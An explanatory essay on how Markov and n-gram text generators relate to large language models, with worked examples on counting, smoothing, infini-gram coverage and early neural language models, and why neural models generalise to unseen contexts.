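# Why large language models can do more, and are worth more, than Markov and n-gram text generators

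## What Markov text generators and large language models have in common

Markov text generators and large language models (LLMs) are both language models, which take a piece of text and return a probability for everything that could come next. Markov generators are the oldest kind, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who counted letter sequences in a poem in 1913. Programmers have mostly used them for amusement, for example to turn a novel into nonsensical paragraphs in the novelist's style. LLMs, the newest kind, are the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write working software, and companies sell them on a large scale.

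Both kinds of program have the same inputs and outputs. An engineer could replace the LLM in a chat service with a Markov generator and leave the rest of the code alone. The service would still run, but its replies would have little commercial value. The differences in ability and price must therefore come from how the two programs work internally, since they formally do the same job.

### Predicting one token at a time

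Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The *context* is the sequence of preceding tokens that a model uses to predict the next one. The *next-token distribution* is the set of probabilities, adding up to 1, that the model gives to each token in its vocabulary coming next.

To produce text, a program runs a short loop around the model. It passes in the context, gets back the distribution, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities and adds that token to the end of the text. If the context is now longer than the model can take, the program drops the oldest token. Then it starts again. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013), describes this loop for a letter-based Markov generator he had written about thirty years earlier. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers",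 in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, an online notebook that the statistician Cosma Shalizi still revises, describes it for LLMs. The two accounts agree down to the dropping of the oldest symbol. (Most LLM software adds a setting called temperature, which tilts the draw towards the most probable tokens or away from them.)

A *Markov chain of order k* is a random process whose next symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols. An *n-gram model* is a Markov model of text that estimates its probabilities by counting sequences of *n* tokens in a corpus, that is, a body of text. The bigram model, with *n* = 2, looks back one token, and a very small one fits on a page. Take this corpus:

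*The dog chased the cat. The cat saw the bird.*

Ignore capitals, treat the full stop as a token and imagine one more full stop before the first word. The vocabulary has seven tokens, and the counts give this table:

| Current token | What followed it in the corpus | Next-token distribution |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat (twice), dog, bird | cat 1/2, dog 1/4, bird 1/4 |
| cat | full stop, saw | full stop 1/2, saw 1/2 |
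| dog | chased | chased 1 |
| chased | the | the 1 |
| saw | the | the 1 |
| bird | full stop | full stop 1 |
| full stop | the (twice) | the 1 |

Running the loop on this table can produce "the dog chased the bird", a sensible sentence that is not in the corpus. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, including the full stop, gives 1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. Each of the two original sentences also has probability 1/16, so the model is as likely to produce this new sentence as either of them. It can also produce "the cat saw the cat saw the dog chased the cat", with probability 1/256, because its choice of what follows "cat" does not depend on whether the sentence already has a verb.

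The usual score for such a model is its *loss*, the average negative log probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the next sentence is "the dog chased the bird", four of its six tokens had probability 1 and add nothing to the total, while the other two had probability 1/4 and add 1.39 each (in natural logarithms). The loss is 2.77 divided by 6, or 0.46. The exponential of the loss, the *perplexity*, is easier to picture. Here it is 1.59, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.59 equally likely tokens. Guessing uniformly among all seven tokens would give a perplexity of 7. Counts can also be too sparse to cover plausible sentences. In the corpus "saw" never follows "bird", so the model gives "the bird saw the cat" probability zero, and its loss on that sentence is infinite.

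LLMs use the same score, and developers train them in two stages. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers inside a neural network, to lower the loss on a very large corpus. In *post-training*, they train the model further on examples, human preferences or checked results, which changes what it tends to produce. After both stages, the model still turns a context into a next-token distribution.

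The objective of predicting the next token does not in itself limit what a model can do, even for a task like writing programs. Multiplying next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text of any length. Shalizi also cites his theorem with James Crutchfield, which shows that if a predictor gets the next-symbol distribution right and updates its internal state from only the old state and the latest symbol, it gets the distribution right arbitrarily far ahead. Bigram models and LLMs both fall short of the objective, but LLMs come closer.

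### Markov, Shannon and Dissociated Press

Markov studied letter sequences to win an argument about probability, not to generate text. His rival Pavel Nekrasov held that the law of large numbers, by which the average of many trials settles towards a fixed value, required independent events, and had gone on to derive free will from this claim. Markov had already proved that dependent events can obey the law too. As an example, he took the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and sorted them by hand into vowels and consonants. He found 8,638 vowels, and 1,104 places where one vowel directly followed another. Hayes calculates in American Scientist that independent letters would have produced about 3,731 such pairs. In Markov's sample, the probability of a vowel was 0.13 after a vowel and 0.66 after a consonant, and these next-token probabilities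 make up a bigram model with a vocabulary of two.

Markov also tried a context of two letters. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, repeated the count by computer and got nearly the same results. For each context length, a coefficient measures how far the dependence between letters reduces the variation in the share of vowels. Sabatini got 0.303 for one letter and 0.199 for two, while Markov got 0.303 and 0.195. Markov's figures imply that the probability of another consonant is 0.34 after one consonant but about 0.13 after two in a row, so knowing the second letter helps predict the next one.

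Statistical text generation began with the American engineer Claude Shannon, who printed a series of samples that grew closer to English in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). When he drew words independently, according to their frequency, the sample began "representing and speedily is an good apt or". When he made each word depend on the one before, the sample included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. He noticed that the samples stayed coherent over about twice the range that the statistics covered. To generate text from word pairs without a table, he opened a book at random and wrote down a word, then opened it elsewhere, read until he found that word again, and wrote down the word that followed. He then repeated the search with the new word. He stopped at pairs because "the labor involved becomes enormous at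 the next stage."

In the same paper, Shannon proved a result that bears on every later language model. Let *F_N* be the uncertainty about the next symbol given the previous *N* − 1 symbols. As *N* grows, *F_N* never rises, and it approaches a limit *H*, the entropy of the source. A longer context therefore cannot make a perfect predictor worse, and *H* is the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve over the long run. Counting only structure over distances up to about eight letters, Shannon estimated that English text is roughly 50% redundant, meaning that the language determines about half of what people write and the writer chooses the rest.

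Programmers later automated the procedure with the books. One such program, Dissociated Press, appears in HAKMEM, a 1972 collection of programming tricks, and later came with the text editor Emacs. It prints a few consecutive words from a source text, finds another place where the last word or words occur, continues from there, and repeats. Its output is usually grammatical over short stretches but has no overall direction. The subtitle of Hayes's 1983 column on such programs refers to turning literature into drivel.

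### An LLM written out as a Markov chain

LLMs are formally Markov chains too, although they appear to break with this tradition. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) sets out the equivalence for any model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a maximum context length, or context window, of *K* tokens.

A large language model is a Markov chain if its state is taken to be the whole context rather than the last token. For a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a context window of *K* tokens, every string of one to *K* tokens is a state. From each state the chain can move to exactly *T* others, one for each token the model might add. Once the string is *K* tokens long, adding a token drops the first one. *Transformers as Markov processes*, an informal explanation on the website of HLRS, the Stuttgart supercomputing centre, points to the line in a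 small public GPT program that crops over-long text. Two documents that end in the same *K* tokens therefore put the model in the same state, whatever came before. Because the model's parameters stay fixed while it generates, the probabilities of its next state depend only on the current one, which is the definition of a Markov chain. The chain can be described as order 1 on strings or order *K* on tokens.

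With two possible tokens (*T* = 2) and strings of at most three tokens (*K* = 3), there are two strings of one token (0 and 1), four of two and eight of three, which makes 14 states. The string 0 can lead to 00 or 01 but never to 10; the full string 011 drops its first digit and leads to 110 or 111. The table of transition probabilities has 14 × 14 = 196 cells, and only 28 of them, two in each row, can be above zero. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-style network on 40 binary digits generated by a rule about the three previous digits, then built an ordinary 14 × 14 Markov matrix by recording the network's next-token probabilities for each possible string.

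Nobody will write out the full table for a commercial model. If *T* and *K* are both 100,000, round figures in the range of current systems, there are 100,000^100,000, or 10^500,000, full-length contexts. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so no conceivable device could store the table. Nor could it be estimated from examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with a much shorter window, Zekri and colleagues compared about 5 × 10^11 training tokens with roughly 10^9632 transition probabilities that could be above zero. Each training token is one observation of one entry, so practically every entry goes unobserved.

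A count-based model keeps its table manageable by using a low order. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a bigram model has 10^5 contexts and a trigram model 10^10, and each further token of context multiplies the number by 100,000. An LLM uses a long context without storing a table. Its parameters, somewhere between 10^9 and 10^11 by Shalizi's estimate and more in some models, define a function that calculates the row of next-token probabilities for any context when it is needed, including contexts nobody has written. Both programs are Markov chains, and both supply the sampling loop with a row of probabilities. They differ in the kind of function that produces the row, how much context it uses, the text it was trained on and any later training.

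The equivalence has consequences of its own, but they are slight. Zekri and colleagues proved that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, which means that if the model runs long enough, the text it produces no longer depends on the prompt. Their toy network reached this distribution in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. For a real model, the guarantee has almost no practical value. Their bound on the remaining influence of the prompt is (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1) after *n* steps, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in *K* steps. With 10^500,000 possible destinations, ε cannot exceed 10^−500,000, so the bound stays indistinguishable from 1 for longer than anyone could run a computer. Real models may settle sooner than the bound guarantees, but the theorem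 gives no reason to expect this within any text that a person would read.

### "Just" a Markov model

People draw opposite conclusions from this, and Shalizi puts both in one heading, "It's Just a Markov Model" and "You Can Do That with Just a Markov Model!?!!?!" The first is a useful corrective to mystification, since finite-order Markov models of language are old and students can write one in a first programming course. The second leaves the success of LLMs to be explained. For decades people improved Markov models with variable context lengths and various ways of pooling evidence between contexts, but as far as Shalizi knows, none of these models came close to what LLMs do. His short answer is that the network performs a complicated implicit smoothing across contexts. Plain counting provides no information about what follows a context that is absent from the training data, whereas the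 network draws on contexts that are similar in ways that proved useful during training.

Shalizi proposes a way to test how much of the credit belongs to that smoothing and how much to sheer resources. His test uses Lempel-Ziv, the compression method behind the program gzip, which builds a dictionary of repeated strings. Any compressor implies a language model, because a code of *L* bits for a text corresponds to a probability of 2^−L. The test would give Lempel-Ziv as much memory as an LLM uses for its parameters, feed it the same corpus and put the result in a chatbot. He expects a perplexity comparable to the LLM's, because Lempel-Ziv provably reaches Shannon's limit *H* on any statistically stable source if it gets enough data. He concedes that the whole web may not be enough. The closest attempt he lists used ordinary gzip, which has far less memory than an LLM.

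Shalizi also gives an example of a process that no finite-order Markov chain can capture exactly, the *even process*. It is generated by a machine with two states, A and B. In A, the machine either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in unbroken blocks of even length, and the sequence 010 never occurs. Giving the next symbol its exact probability takes only one bit of memory, which records whether the number of 1s so far in the current block is odd or even. A chain of order *k* can work this out if its last *k* symbols include a 0. If they are all 1s, it cannot tell where the block began. For even *k*, the best it can then do is give the next 1 a probability of 2/3, when the correct probability is either 1/2 or 1.

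*Markov order* is the shortest stretch of the past that suffices for perfect prediction, and *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) uses the even process to show that a source with two hidden states can have infinite order. A model that sees only the last *k* symbols of this process falls short only when they are all 1s. For even *k*, this happens with probability 2^(−k/2), which is one time in 32 at order 10 and one in 1,024 at order 20. At order 1,000, it is too rare to expect in the lifetime of the universe. Finite order therefore hardly limits accuracy for this source. The influence of the past may fade more slowly in other sources, and *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) studies how long a context has to be in general when hidden states drive the visible symbols.

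Shalizi's stronger point is that a Markov table is wasteful. It approximates the even process with a growing set of ever longer contexts, each with its own rule, when one bit of memory and two rules would be enough. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes a method that looks for hidden states directly. The method recovered the two-state machine from 10,000 symbols while examining histories only three symbols long. Shalizi extends the criticism to LLMs, where it seems too strong. A network has no memory beyond its window, but inside the window it computes a function, and it could use the same rule in every context to work out whether the current block of 1s is odd or even so far. Experiments would have to show whether training produces that rule or a collection of special cases. Shalizi himself says he has no idea what the limitation means in practice.

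### Memory outside the context

The equivalence holds for a model whose only input is its own last *K* tokens. Many LLM products no longer work that way, because the software around the model lets it write files, run programs and read the results back later.

A language model with a bounded context that always picks the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so there are computations it cannot perform. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) showed that adding an external memory can remove this limit without retraining the model. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory of named slots. In each cycle, a simple program fetched a prompt from one particular slot, passed it to the model, searched the reply for assignments of the form *name = "value"* and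 stored those values, one of which determined the next prompt. With fifteen short instruction prompts, the system exactly simulated a known universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape that can run any algorithm.

Even the separate memory is unnecessary. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) and its successor, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), consider a loop in which the model may add more than one token per step while its window moves forward by only one. The text between the window and the end of the string forms a growing queue that the model reads later, and this queue serves as unlimited memory. The loop matches the Lag system, a formal model of computation from 1963 that is known to be universal.

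The Markov description would apply again if the state included the contents of the disk, because the next state would then depend only on the present one. But the same is true of any computer running any program, even a spreadsheet, so calling the system "Markov" would not distinguish it from other software.

Outside memory by itself does not put LLMs in a different class from n-gram models either. A Lag system is a finite table that pairs each context with an output, much like an n-gram table without the randomness, and some of these tables can run any algorithm if given unlimited memory. A table of counts from novels cannot do this because it has the wrong rows. The construction by Schuurmans depended on the model giving the right reply to each prompt in a finite list. The prompts used an invented notation, which the model had to follow from a few examples in the context.

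## How n-gram models count text, and where counting fails

An n-gram model's estimate for a token is a ratio of two counts:

P(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

This ratio produced the table for the two-sentence corpus about the dog, the cat and the bird, and no other table with the same context length would give that corpus a higher probability. Problems arise when the table is applied to text outside the corpus.

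*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that counting should work perfectly if the context could span many pages and the corpus contained every reasonable sentence several times. In practice, a web search for an ordinary sentence usually finds no exact match, and *n* = 4 or 5 is about the limit. The same text gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A reader expects "England" or "the UK" next, but a 3-gram model uses only "city in", which doesn't identify the city as London. A longer context would include "London", but most longer contexts have never occurred before.

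### How much of a new text has occurred before

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^4, or 6.25 × 10^18, possible four-word contexts. The largest training corpora hold on the order of 10^13 tokens. Each position in a corpus supplies one context, so a corpus of that size can cover at most one context in 625,000. A context that occurs only once is still of little use, because one example of the next word is a poor guide to the distribution of possible next words.

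This arithmetic overstates the problem, since nearly all of those contexts are gibberish that nobody will write. A fairer measure is the share of n-grams in new, sensible text that already occurred in the training text. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, measured this on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus with about a million words of training text. They replaced words outside a 10,000-word vocabulary with a placeholder, so every single word in the test text had occurred in the training text, but only 8.6% of the five-word sequences had.

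Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, worked at the other end of the scale. They counted sequences in 975 billion tokens of English web text, after deleting duplicate lines. (The line "Add to" alone had appeared 1.37 billion times.)

| Length of sequence | Share of test sequences found in one million words (Chelba and colleagues) | Different sequences in 975 billion tokens (Buck and colleagues) |
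|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.6 billion |
| 2 | 81% | 15.3 billion |
| 3 | 42% | 61.9 billion |
| 4 | 18% | 156.8 billion |
| 5 | 8.6% | 263.7 billion |

In the small corpus, the share keeps falling, to 2.0% for nine-word sequences. In the large corpus, each different pair occurs about 64 times on average, but each different five-token sequence occurs only 3.7 times, and stock phrases raise that average. So the counts for longer sequences are low even with nearly a million times more text. Simple language does not solve this either. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) used 529 million tokens of machine-written children's stories with a small vocabulary, and 60% of the eight-token sequences appeared only once.

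An n-gram model can fail on a phrase because its training text lacks that exact sequence of words. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) describes an Arabic-to-English system whose 5-gram model was built from 630 million tokens, mostly news. Where a human translator wrote "controversial press statements", the system produced "press statements of controversial and accused him", because the correct sequence did not appear in the model's training text. That text surely contained thousands of other adjective-noun pairs, but an n-gram table stores each sequence as a separate entry, so none of them counted as evidence for this one.

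### Backoff and smoothing

For decades most of the work on n-gram models went into getting rid of the zero probabilities that plain counting gives to unseen sequences.

*Backoff* means falling back on a shorter context. If the corpus has no example of "the bird saw", the program looks for "bird saw", and if that is missing too, it uses the overall frequency of "saw". But the probabilities of the tokens that did follow "the bird" already add up to 1, so giving any probability to "saw" takes the total above 1. Proper methods first subtract a little probability from the tokens that did occur, which is called discounting, and then share it among those that did not. Slava Katz published one such method in 1987.

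Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney improved on it in 1995 by changing what the shorter context measures. The usual illustration is "Francisco". It may be a frequent word in a newspaper, but it follows almost nothing except "San". A model needs the fallback mainly when the current context has little to say about the next word, and there "Francisco" is a bad guess however often it occurs. A word such as "yesterday" follows hundreds of different words and is a better one. Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore ranks words in the fallback by the number of different contexts in which they have appeared. For a bigram model, with *v* as the current token and *w* as a candidate for the next, one common form is:

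P(w | v) = max(count(vw) − d, 0) / count(v) + λ(v) × (different tokens that precede w) / (different pairs in the corpus)

Here *d* is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. The factor λ(v) is *d* times the number of different tokens that follow *v*, divided by count(v), which equals the total probability that the discount frees up.

The two-sentence corpus contains ten different pairs. "Cat" occurs twice and "dog" once, but both appear only after "the", so each has a fallback share of 1/10. With *d* = 0.75, the probability of "saw" after "bird" rises from zero to 0.75 × 1/10, or 0.075. The sentence "the bird saw the cat", which had an infinite loss under plain counting, now has a loss of 1.34 and a perplexity of 3.8. The added probability is taken from pairs that did occur, so "the dog chased the bird" falls from a probability of 1/16 to about 1 in 1,560. The drop is this large because the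 corpus is so small. With more text, the discounts matter less because they are subtracted from larger counts.

Smoothing helps an n-gram model handle sequences missing from its training data, but it doesn't make long contexts informative. On the Penn Treebank, Chelba and colleagues got a test perplexity of 143 from a Kneser-Ney model with both *n* = 5 and *n* = 9, while the Katz model's perplexity worsened from 167 to 182. They attributed the stall to falling coverage, because a model with *n* = 9 nearly always ends up using shorter sequences. The neural networks in the same experiments kept improving with longer contexts.

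### Two trillion tokens

In 2007 a group at Google tried to solve the coverage problem with volume. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models for machine translation on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the resulting models held up to 300 billion n-grams. (The title of their paper already called these tables "large language models".)

At that size, Kneser-Ney becomes computationally demanding. It also needs complete counts, because it uses the number of different contexts in which each word appears, and that number can't be recovered once rare pairs are removed. Google released counts from a trillion tokens of web text in 2006, but left out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times. Buck and colleagues note that this made the counts unsuitable for Kneser-Ney.

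The Google group used a cruder rule, which they named *stupid backoff*. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application, set it out:

S(w | context) = count(context followed by w) / count(context), if that sequence occurs in the corpus

S(w | context) = 0.4 × S(w | context without its first token), if it does not

When no context is left, the score is the count of *w* divided by the number of tokens in the corpus. The factor can vary with the length of the sequence, but a constant 0.4 is simpler. In the two-sentence corpus, which has 12 tokens, the score of "saw" after "bird" is 0.4 × 1/12, or 0.033, and after "the bird" it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/12, or 0.013.

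The letter S stands for score, because these numbers are not probabilities and need not sum to 1. After "bird", the full stop scores 1 and the other six tokens together score 0.33, for a total of 1.33. A translation system can still use these scores, since it only has to rank candidate sentences. They are also fast to compute, because each machine in a cluster can work directly from its own counts. Brants and colleagues found that stupid backoff took little computation to train on large corpora and approached the quality of Kneser-Ney.

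More text did improve the translations. Researchers usually grade translations with BLEU, which scores them from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences they share with human ones. Monz reports that in the 2007 results, each doubling of news text added about 0.5 points, and each doubling of general web text about 0.15. At those rates, gaining one point takes four times as much news text or about a hundred times as much web text. Buck and colleagues later added web text to an English-to-Spanish system. Going from 50 million lines to 800 million, or four doublings, added 1.0 point on one year's test and 0.3 on another's. They warn that even these gains may be overstated, because the web text could have included some of the test sentences.

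The test sentences came from the news, so the gap between news and web text makes sense if a table only helps with sequences it contains. The perplexities Buck and colleagues report only partly fit this explanation. For French, a mixture of smaller, cleaner corpora, many of them news, predicted news articles better than the web model did, with a perplexity of 62 against 66. For English, the web model did much better, with 59 against 94, so enough text can outweigh a poor match.

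### Infini-gram and matches of any length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to find out what counting can do. Earlier n-gram models were restricted to a small corpus and a small *n*, but its index covers 5 trillion tokens and has no maximum context length. It is the closest work at this scale to Shalizi's proposed experiment, which would give a plain dictionary method the data and memory of an LLM.

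The model uses a *longest-suffix rule*. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then counts what came after it. Suppose the prompt is "the dog saw the" and the corpus is again the two sentences. "Dog saw the" never occurs. "Saw the" occurs once, before "bird", so the model gives "bird" a probability of 1. Liu and colleagues call an estimate *sparse* when, as here, the corpus contains only one continuation. The probabilities add up to 1 without discounting because the model fixes the length of the match before it considers any particular next token.

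A table of all sequences of all lengths would be impossibly large. For 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would take 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead used a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. In the word "banana", for example, the endings in alphabetical order are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. They start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and those numbers in that order are the suffix array. To count "an", a program looks for the endings that begin with "an". Sorting puts these next to each other, in second and third place, so the program can get the count of two from the positions of the first and last. It finds those positions by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 halvings for 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or 10 terabytes for the corpus of 1.4 trillion, and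 returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average.

To test the unlimited model's predictions, Liu and colleagues used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. They took 50 held-out documents from each part of the collection and removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out text. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The unlimited model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data.

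Agreement rose with the length of the match and was above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long. Sparse estimates, which covered more than half of all tokens, were also right 75% of the time. Coverage was no longer the obstacle it had been on the Penn Treebank, since for over 90% of tokens the last four tokens had occurred together in the index. But the median match was only six tokens long, often a piece of a phrase that contained little about the document's subject.

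The model was good at finishing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, such as "born in", and names. Given "educated at Tr", it supplied "inity College". It was poor at facts, such as predicting the first token of a name. Completing "Trinity" from "Tr" requires only the spelling of a well-known name, but choosing Trinity in the first place depends on whom the sentence is about. That person's name may lie outside the matched text, or may never have appeared with this wording in the text the model counted. Liu and colleagues likewise suspect that the model had too little context.

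They did not compute a perplexity for the model on its own. A sparse estimate gives zero probability to every token but one, so a single wrong one makes the perplexity infinite, and a quarter of the sparse estimates were wrong. The 47% agreement is a generous score because it counts a confident mistake the same as any other miss, whereas the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct token approaches zero.

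Das and colleagues have since measured how loss changes with the maximum match length, using their corpus of children's stories. They mixed infini-gram with overall token frequencies to remove zero probabilities. The loss improved up to *n* = 4, then got worse and levelled off, because long exact matches became rare. The longest-suffix rule always uses the longer match, even when it has one example and the shorter one has thousands. Their corpus was small, and mixing in single-token frequencies is about the weakest form of smoothing, so with a better method the loss would probably have flattened out instead of getting worse, as it did with Kneser-Ney on the Penn Treebank. Neither result suggests that longer matches would have fixed the problems with counting.

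Infini-gram did, however, help when it was combined with a neural model. Liu and colleagues averaged the two distributions, using weights tuned separately for sparse and other estimates. The test perplexity of Llama-2 70B, a large neural model from Meta, fell from 4.65 to 4.20 with the Pile as the source of counts, and to 3.95 with a further 1.4 trillion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version with both sets of counts reached 4.42, which beat the 70-billion version without them. Where Llama-2 had given the actual token a very low probability, the counts still predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time. An exact record of what people have written evidently contains details that a network of that size had not retained. How much of the gain would carry over to new text is less clear, because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a leaked test sentence cannot be clearly distinguished from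 an ordinary quotation.

Adding infini-gram counts to a neural model improved perplexity, but in preliminary tests Liu and colleagues found that it might not help open-ended generation and could even harm it. The infini-gram part sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. The researchers concluded that the combined model was not ready to replace neural models.

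Later researchers have mostly used infini-gram for search. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and applied it to 46 terabytes. They searched web crawls for questions from well-known AI tests and found heavy overlap for several, up to 40% for the reading test SQuAD. So some of the apparent skill of LLMs on old tests may be recall that a table could match. OLMoTrace, a tool described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), uses infini-gram queries to find stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends such searches to inexact matches, where a word may be replaced by one with a similar meaning.

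N-grams have also returned as parts of neural models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a model that uses the last few tokens to look up entries in a large table, much as an n-gram model does. The entries are trained vectors instead of counts, and the network adjusts each one to the wider context before using it. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies the same idea as a way to add capacity with almost no extra computation per token. Both designs use the table for local patterns and the network for everything that depends on the rest of the text.

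### Fluent text with no structure

The output of a pure counting model is easiest to see when the tokens are characters. Yoav Goldberg's *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* (2015) builds such a model in about 30 lines of Python. It responds to a popular blog post by Andrej Karpathy, which showed recurrent neural networks imitating Shakespeare and computer code one character at a time. Goldberg thought many readers were impressed for the wrong reasons, so he ran plain counts, without smoothing, on the same texts.

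The program needed very little context when trained on Shakespeare. After the letters "ello", it chose mostly among a space, a punctuation mark and a "w", as in "hello" and "mellow". Its output was poor at order 2, meaning two characters of context, but read like English at order 4. At orders 7 and 10, roughly one or two short words, Goldberg found the output quite passable as Shakespeare and about as good as the network's samples.

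He then trained it on the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Order 10 gave junk. At order 15 the output made some sense but jumped abruptly from one thing to another, and at order 20 it looked fairly good line by line. Some of that improvement is probably copying, because longer contexts are more likely to have occurred only once, and after such a context the program can only repeat the original. Even at order 20 the indentation was wrong and the brackets did not match. A programmer may close a bracket hundreds of characters after opening it, far beyond the reach of a 20-character window. This matters more for code than for imitation Shakespeare, because code with an unclosed bracket will not run, while a speech can still sound like a speech even if its end does not fit its beginning.

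Goldberg saw that he could fix this fault by hand, by adding to the context a record of whether a bracket was still open and another of the indentation. But someone would have to think of each feature, and each one would split the counts into still smaller groups. Karpathy's network had closed its brackets without such help, and that was what impressed Goldberg. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) reports single cells in such networks that track quotes, brackets and line length.

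## How neural models predict after contexts they have never seen

An n-gram table could not use other adjective-noun pairs as evidence for "controversial press statements", but a neural language model can use one sentence as evidence for another that shares almost no words with it. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) explains how, using the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom". This sentence should make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, because "dog" plays much the same role as "cat", "room" as "bedroom", and so on. The two sentences share only the word "in", so a trigram table built from the first has no entry for any pair of neighbouring words in the second.

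### Words as vectors

Bengio and colleagues gave each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a *vector*, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that researchers now usually call an *embedding*. The numbers start out random. To predict the next word, the network looks up the vectors of the previous *n* − 1 words and joins them end to end into one long list, *x*. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

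y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Here *b* and *d* are lists of numbers, and *W*, *U* and *H* are tables of weights. The function tanh squeezes each number it receives to between −1 and 1, which allows a combination of context words to have an effect that the same words would not have separately. The last step turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(y_i) / (sum of e^(y_j) over all words j)

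The exponential of any score is positive, so no word gets a probability of zero, and the model needs no discounting or backoff.

Training goes through the corpus one position at a time, slightly adjusting the weights and the vectors of the context words to make the word that actually came next more probable. "Cat" and "kitten" both occur before words such as "purred". The same weights produce the score of "purred" in both cases, so training pushes the vectors of "cat" and "kitten" in the same direction, without anyone labeling the words as alike. The network's output changes only gradually as its input changes, so words with similar vectors lead to similar predictions.

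Suppose a corpus contains "cat drank milk" twice and "man drank beer" six times. "Kitten" occurs elsewhere, in sentences like those that mention cats, but is never followed by "drank". An n-gram model has no count for "kitten drank", so it backs off to "drank" and discards "kitten", the only word in the context that suggests milk. "Beer" followed "drank" in six of eight cases, so the model gives it a probability of 0.75.

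A simplified vector model might use two numbers per word. Suppose training has produced the vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0.9, 0.1) for "kitten" and (0, 1) for "man". After "drank", the score of "milk" is three times the first number and the score of "beer" is three times the second. (These values are invented, and the example ignores all other words.) For "kitten", the scores are 2.7 and 0.3, so the probability of "milk" is e^2.7 / (e^2.7 + e^0.3), or 0.92.

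| Context | Times in the corpus | Probability of "milk" from counts with backoff | Probability of "milk" from vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat drank | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| man drank | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| kitten drank | 0 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

If the next training sentence is "the cat drank cream", the count table changes its entries for "cat drank" and for "drank". In the vector model, the training step adds a small multiple of the vector for "cat" to the weights that score "cream". The score of "cream" then rises after every word whose vector overlaps with that of "cat", including words not in the sentence, such as "kitten". Multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products gives the size of the rise, which is 1 unit for "cat" itself, 0.9 for "kitten" and none for "man".

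### Parameters that every context shares

An n-gram table has separate parameters for each context, whereas the network uses the same weights for all of them. For a vocabulary of *V* words, *m* numbers per word and *h* intermediate values inside the tanh, Bengio and colleagues give the number of parameters as:

V(1 + nm + h) + h(1 + (n − 1)m)

Their largest experiment used 14 million words of Associated Press news, with *V* = 17,964, *m* = 100, *h* = 60 and *n* = 6. The network had 11.9 million parameters to cover about 1.9 × 10^21 possible five-word contexts. A sixth word of context would add 1.8 million parameters but multiply the number of possible contexts by 17,964. The network saved parameters but needed more computation, because it had to score the whole vocabulary at every step. Five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

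On the Brown corpus, a varied collection with 800,000 words of training text, the network's perplexity fell from 293 to 279 when its context grew from two words to four. The same change lowered the perplexity of an n-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing only from 323 to 321. The best n-gram model, at 312, sorted words into 500 classes and counted sequences of classes. Such models made some use of similarity between words, but they treated any two words as either fully alike or not alike at all. On the news text, the classes did not help.

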